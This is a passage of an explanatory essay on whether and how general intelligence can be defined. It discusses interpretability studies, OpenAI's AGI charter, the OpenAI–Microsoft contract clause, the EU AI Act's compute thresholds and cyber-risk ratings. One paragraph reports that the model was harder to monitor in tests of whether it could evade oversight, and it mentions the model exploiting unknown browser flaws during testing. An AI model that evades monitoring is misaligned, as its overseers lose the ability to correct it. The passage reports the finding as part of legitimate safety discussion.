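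Méloux and colleagues tested the two main strategies for finding a mechanism:

- **Start with the location.** They looked for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, then for logical operations that matched the activity of the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
- **Start with the algorithm.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each step might occur. A match counted only if changing the activity at those places always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, and both algorithms had some.

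Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network in these experiments had exactly one interpretation of the first kind, and choosing the simplest explanation did not reduce the number to one.

These were toy networks, and a task with only four cases offers few chances to catch a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but stopped falling after about four operations. Language models do far more tasks, which may limit the possible explanations, but they are also far larger. Méloux and colleagues admit that the problem might disappear at that scale, but reasonably say that someone would have to show it.

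Anderson showed that different combinations of representation and process could produce the same behaviour. This problem can remain with complete access to a system's internals. In these networks, different accounts of the representation and process fit the same internal activity, even after the researchers intervened on it.

Whether competing explanations undermine a threshold depends on what they have in common. Suppose a rule requires a system to compute "exclusive or" by first checking whether at least one input is true. The network passes under one acceptable explanation and fails under another. Unless researchers agree on a stricter standard, an inspector has no good reason to prefer either verdict. But if every acceptable explanation implied that the network calculates its answers rather than retrieving them, the inspector could apply a rule against retrieval without knowing which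 explanation was right.

Detailed requirements are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem. An inspector who found something like an orchestration layer would have to show that it was really part of the system's organisation and not just a product of one of many possible ways to divide the system up.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if people want them for prediction and control. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics with different underlying quantities but the same predictions. This is a good answer for someone who treats mechanism as evidence of intelligence, but not for someone who defines intelligence by mechanism, because that definition requires a fact about which process took place.

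### Grading what researchers find

Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to compare such findings. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | One internal pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in words and pictures |
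| State of the world | Facts about things, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's record of the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that generates them | The rotation method for modular addition |

Memorised texts and shallow shortcuts fall below all three. The scheme is useful because researchers can test whether a model has each kind of internal structure, and the structure doesn't have to resemble a brain. They can also use it without having to say that a model understands either everything it talks about or nothing. Someone who agrees with Searle that no program is sufficient for understanding will reject the label, but can still use the scheme to distinguish mechanisms.

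The scheme grades individual mechanisms, but a threshold for general intelligence has to apply to a whole system. The network that learnt to add by rotation reaches the highest grade, yet no one would call it generally intelligent, because it can do nothing else. To turn the scheme into a threshold, someone would have to decide how many subjects a system must understand in this way, which raises the same problem of choosing and weighting tasks as behavioural thresholds do.

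They would also have to decide how to treat a model that mixes good mechanisms with shallow ones. Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. A good mechanism may determine the answer on one occasion and a shallow one on the next. They think this undermines trust in models, because even wide-ranging success can't show which kind of mechanism produced it. They acknowledge that people also use shortcuts, but they think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal.

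That difference may be one of degree, and it could show up in behaviour. A system that overrides its shortcuts should give consistent answers when a problem's wording or content changes but its logic stays the same. If a model did this across many fields, having some shallow mechanisms would be a poor reason to deny it general intelligence, since people have them too.

Beckmann and Queloz also separate crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which means working out a new principle when a new problem requires one. Citing the ARC puzzles, they wrote that language models usually have difficulty with fluid understanding. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have made that judgement out of date as far as performance goes. The scores don't show whether Astra forms a compact internal rule for each new game or combines many partial ones, but interpretability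 might.

### Better as evidence than as a definition

Most of the findings come from toy networks or from models that companies have since replaced, and they usually explain one task at a time. Researchers would need much more than this to define general intelligence by its mechanism. They would have to agree on the level at which to describe the mechanism, choose among explanations that fit the evidence equally well, and decide how much of a system that mixes mechanisms must use the right one.

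At present, researchers can't use these methods to establish that a large model has a particular detailed mechanism, so they could not apply a threshold that required one. These difficulties do not refute the view that intelligence consists in a certain kind of process.

Mechanism can serve as evidence without meeting such a high standard. An explanation that is incomplete, or one of several, may still predict how a system will handle problems it hasn't been given. The rotation circuit indicated that a network would be able to add new numbers, and Claude's method of estimating suggests where its addition might fail. By Bayes' rule, such a finding can change the odds between two hypotheses that predict the same test results.

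Inspection is most valuable when a system does very well on tests and outsiders don't know what was in its training data. If researchers switched off the parts that support recitation and the system's scores collapsed, defenders of behavioural tests would have good reason to doubt those scores. A system that relies on stored answers is likely to fail on new problems.

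## Whether thresholds in contracts and laws need to track intelligence

Companies and legislators have set thresholds for AI systems before anyone has settled what general intelligence is or how to detect it. Some of these thresholds use the word "intelligence", but they usually measure something else, such as profit, computing power or the ability to break into a computer.

A threshold can be discovered or stipulated. The freezing point of water at ordinary pressure was discovered to be 0°C, and anyone who puts it at 5°C is mistaken. A speed limit of 50 km/h is stipulated, so it may be too high for a street with a school, but it can't be false. A contract or a law needs only a stipulated threshold. Its drafters have to decide where to draw a line for a practical purpose, and they can do that without settling what makes a system intelligent or what would show that it is.

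### Work as the standard

OpenAI's 2018 charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that such a system must be capable at different kinds of work and do them without a person directing every action. How it does the work doesn't matter, so even Block's lookup-table machine would qualify if somebody could build one that worked well enough.

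The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

The definition is hard to apply because "most" could refer to kinds of job, hours worked or money paid. The value of work also changes once machines can do it. Suppose a system outperforms people at work that earns 60% of all pay. If competition then cuts the price of that work to a tenth and other work keeps its value, its share falls from 60 units out of 100 to 6 out of 46, or 13%. The system would outperform people at most economically valuable work under the old prices but not the new ones, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

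OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, comes fairly close to testing the charter's standard. It consists of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials. The newsletter Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* adds that GDPval sets one-off tasks rather than jobs that last for months, so a high score would not have shown that Astra met the charter's definition. OpenAI did publish a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps, but that score alone doesn't show whether people would do better. Whether Astra meets the charter's standard is mostly an empirical question, and nobody has yet collected the data to answer it.

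### The agreement with Microsoft

According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, OpenAI and Microsoft's 2019 contract defined AGI in almost exactly the words of OpenAI's charter. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

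The companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, citing documents seen by the news site The Information, reports that a system also had to generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion. The wording Willison quotes requires only the ability to generate those profits, so someone might have had to judge a profit forecast rather than check actual profits.

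Profit depends on the market as well as the system. Suppose a model saves its users $200 billion a year. A company with no competitors could charge them for much of that saving, but if five rivals sold equally good models, the price might fall until the company made hardly any profit. The model's behaviour and mechanism would be the same in both cases, yet it might count as AGI only in the first. This makes the test useless as a theory of intelligence, but it was a reasonable contract term because it ensured that investors could expect their promised return before Microsoft lost its rights.

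In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement didn't specify a test, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how such a panel could decide. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

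They amended the agreement two months later. OpenAI (2026) published the new terms on 27 April, in an announcement that mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
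| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services on which OpenAI can sell its products | Only Microsoft's Azure for programming access, until AGI | Any provider |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. The announcement doesn't quite establish this, because it only summarises the contract and omits the research rights. But according to Siegler, Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which supports their inference. Under the published terms, neither company gains or loses anything if OpenAI declares AGI. The companies replaced a disputed threshold with dates and a cap, which accountants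 can apply.

### Counting computation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and doesn't use the term AGI. Under the Act, such a model displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies that supply one must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

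This is a behavioural description, but the Act contains no list of tasks and no pass mark. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore add an indicative figure. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and it can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is

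$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a billion parameters would reach $10^{23}$ after about 17 trillion tokens.

The description takes precedence over the figure. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used more computation than the figure, and an unusually versatile model can qualify with less.

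Above a second threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing systemic risk. Its provider must also test it, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

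Computation measures how much arithmetic went into training a model, which is neither the model's behaviour nor its internal mechanism. Developers could use $10^{25}$ operations to train a network on randomly shuffled words and get something useless. Conversely, if a better training method needed only a tenth of the computation, a model that would have taken $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would take $5 \times 10^{24}$ and fall below the $10^{25}$ threshold with the same abilities.

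Legislators have good reason to accept such a crude measure, since a developer can calculate the total before training ends, when there is no finished model to test or inspect. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher figure, or of learning that they will reach it. Regulators can use the figure to decide which models to look at first, and correct it when better evidence arrives.

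### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for particular abilities. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests, and limits its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser.

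This threshold depends only on what the system can do. The theft of a hospital's records does the same harm whether the attacking model reasoned its way in or tried a million variations on a known method. "Levels of AGI" also sets no requirement on process, but it requires breadth, whereas a program that could only attack computers might reach this threshold.

Mechanism is relevant when a company chooses its safeguards, because a model's past behaviour may not show what it will do next. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by watching the model's internal activations as well as its written reasoning.

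### Where the dispute would change a decision

Suppose an insurance company pays for an AI system to translate 1,000 letters, and a bilingual clerk checks each translation. If the translations are right, the company has what it paid for, whether the system understood the letters or matched their phrases to stored examples. Someone who defines intelligence by mechanism and someone who defines it by behaviour should both approve the payment.

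This depends on someone being able to check the finished work. A software repair can pass every automated test and still contain a fault that appears a year later. A buyer who can't detect such faults has some reason to care how the system produced the repair.

Now suppose that the company wants the system to answer customers' letters without supervision. It tests the system on 1,000 past letters and finds no mistakes. If future letters resemble the past ones, the company can be 95% confident that the system will get no more than about 0.3% of them wrong. But after a flood or a change in the law, 5% of the letters might concern something new. The test provides no statistical limit on mistakes in those, so the overall rate could be as high as

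$$0.95 \times 0.3\% + 0.05 \times 100\% \approx 5.3\%$$

The company now needs to know how the system produced its earlier answers. A system that applies the terms of each policy to the facts in the letter may handle a new kind of claim, but one that copies the answer to the most similar old letter probably won't. For the same reason, a customer who might later need to multiply longer numbers should prefer the multiplying machine that calculates to the one that only looks up answers in a table.

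The company should test with invented letters about floods and new laws, as a defender of behavioural tests might suggest. But nobody can write a test for an unforeseen event, and some foreseen events are too dangerous to stage. ARC Prize had a similar reason for not treating Astra's game scores as proof of AGI.

Even here, the company only needs to know whether one mechanism will keep working in one set of circumstances. It could have the same concern about a thermostat, so it doesn't have to decide whether the system is intelligent.

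The deeper disagreement would affect a decision if a contract depended on "AGI" and left the word undefined. If the 2025 panel had included one expert who followed Legg and Hutter and another who followed Konigsberg, they might have agreed about everything Astra could do and how it worked, yet voted differently on whether OpenAI's payments to Microsoft should stop. Under the 2019 definition, both could have voted the same way, because the question would have been whether Astra outperformed people at most valuable work. The expert who followed Konigsberg could still have said that such performance wasn't intelligence without changing their vote.

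### Borrowing the word

Critics object that companies that set their own definition of AGI still benefit from the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". The Hindustan Times reports that Altman called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term" days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that Altman had also dismissed the term in August 2025, about two months before OpenAI and Microsoft made billions depend on the panel's verdict on AGI.

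The objection is strongest when the meaning of "AGI" changes between a premise and a conclusion. A company might define AGI as a system that passes a certain test, show that its system passes, and announce that AGI has arrived, but its audience may understand the term quite differently. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" for superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Profits and office work are not evidence that a system has any of these qualities.

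Lawyers often give ordinary words special meanings, which is harmless when the people who rely on those words know the meanings. Many legal systems call a company a "person", for example, and nobody concludes that it is a human being. Microsoft's lawyers knew what AGI meant in their contract, so they weren't misled. The public at a product launch has no such definition to consult, and Brockman didn't supply one.

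Readers can check for this problem by replacing the term with its definition. "OpenAI has built AGI" would become "OpenAI has built a system that could earn $100 billion", which would be important news but would not suggest that a new kind of mind had appeared. The EU's rules would lose much less meaning, because "general-purpose" describes what people can use a model for. The same is true of "critical", which describes a danger.

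Borrowing the term "AGI" can also make people less careful, because anyone who waits for AGI before taking serious precautions may be waiting for something people never agree has happened. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities because of what the model could do to other people's computers, and it announced the restriction before Brockman first said he thought AGI had arrived.
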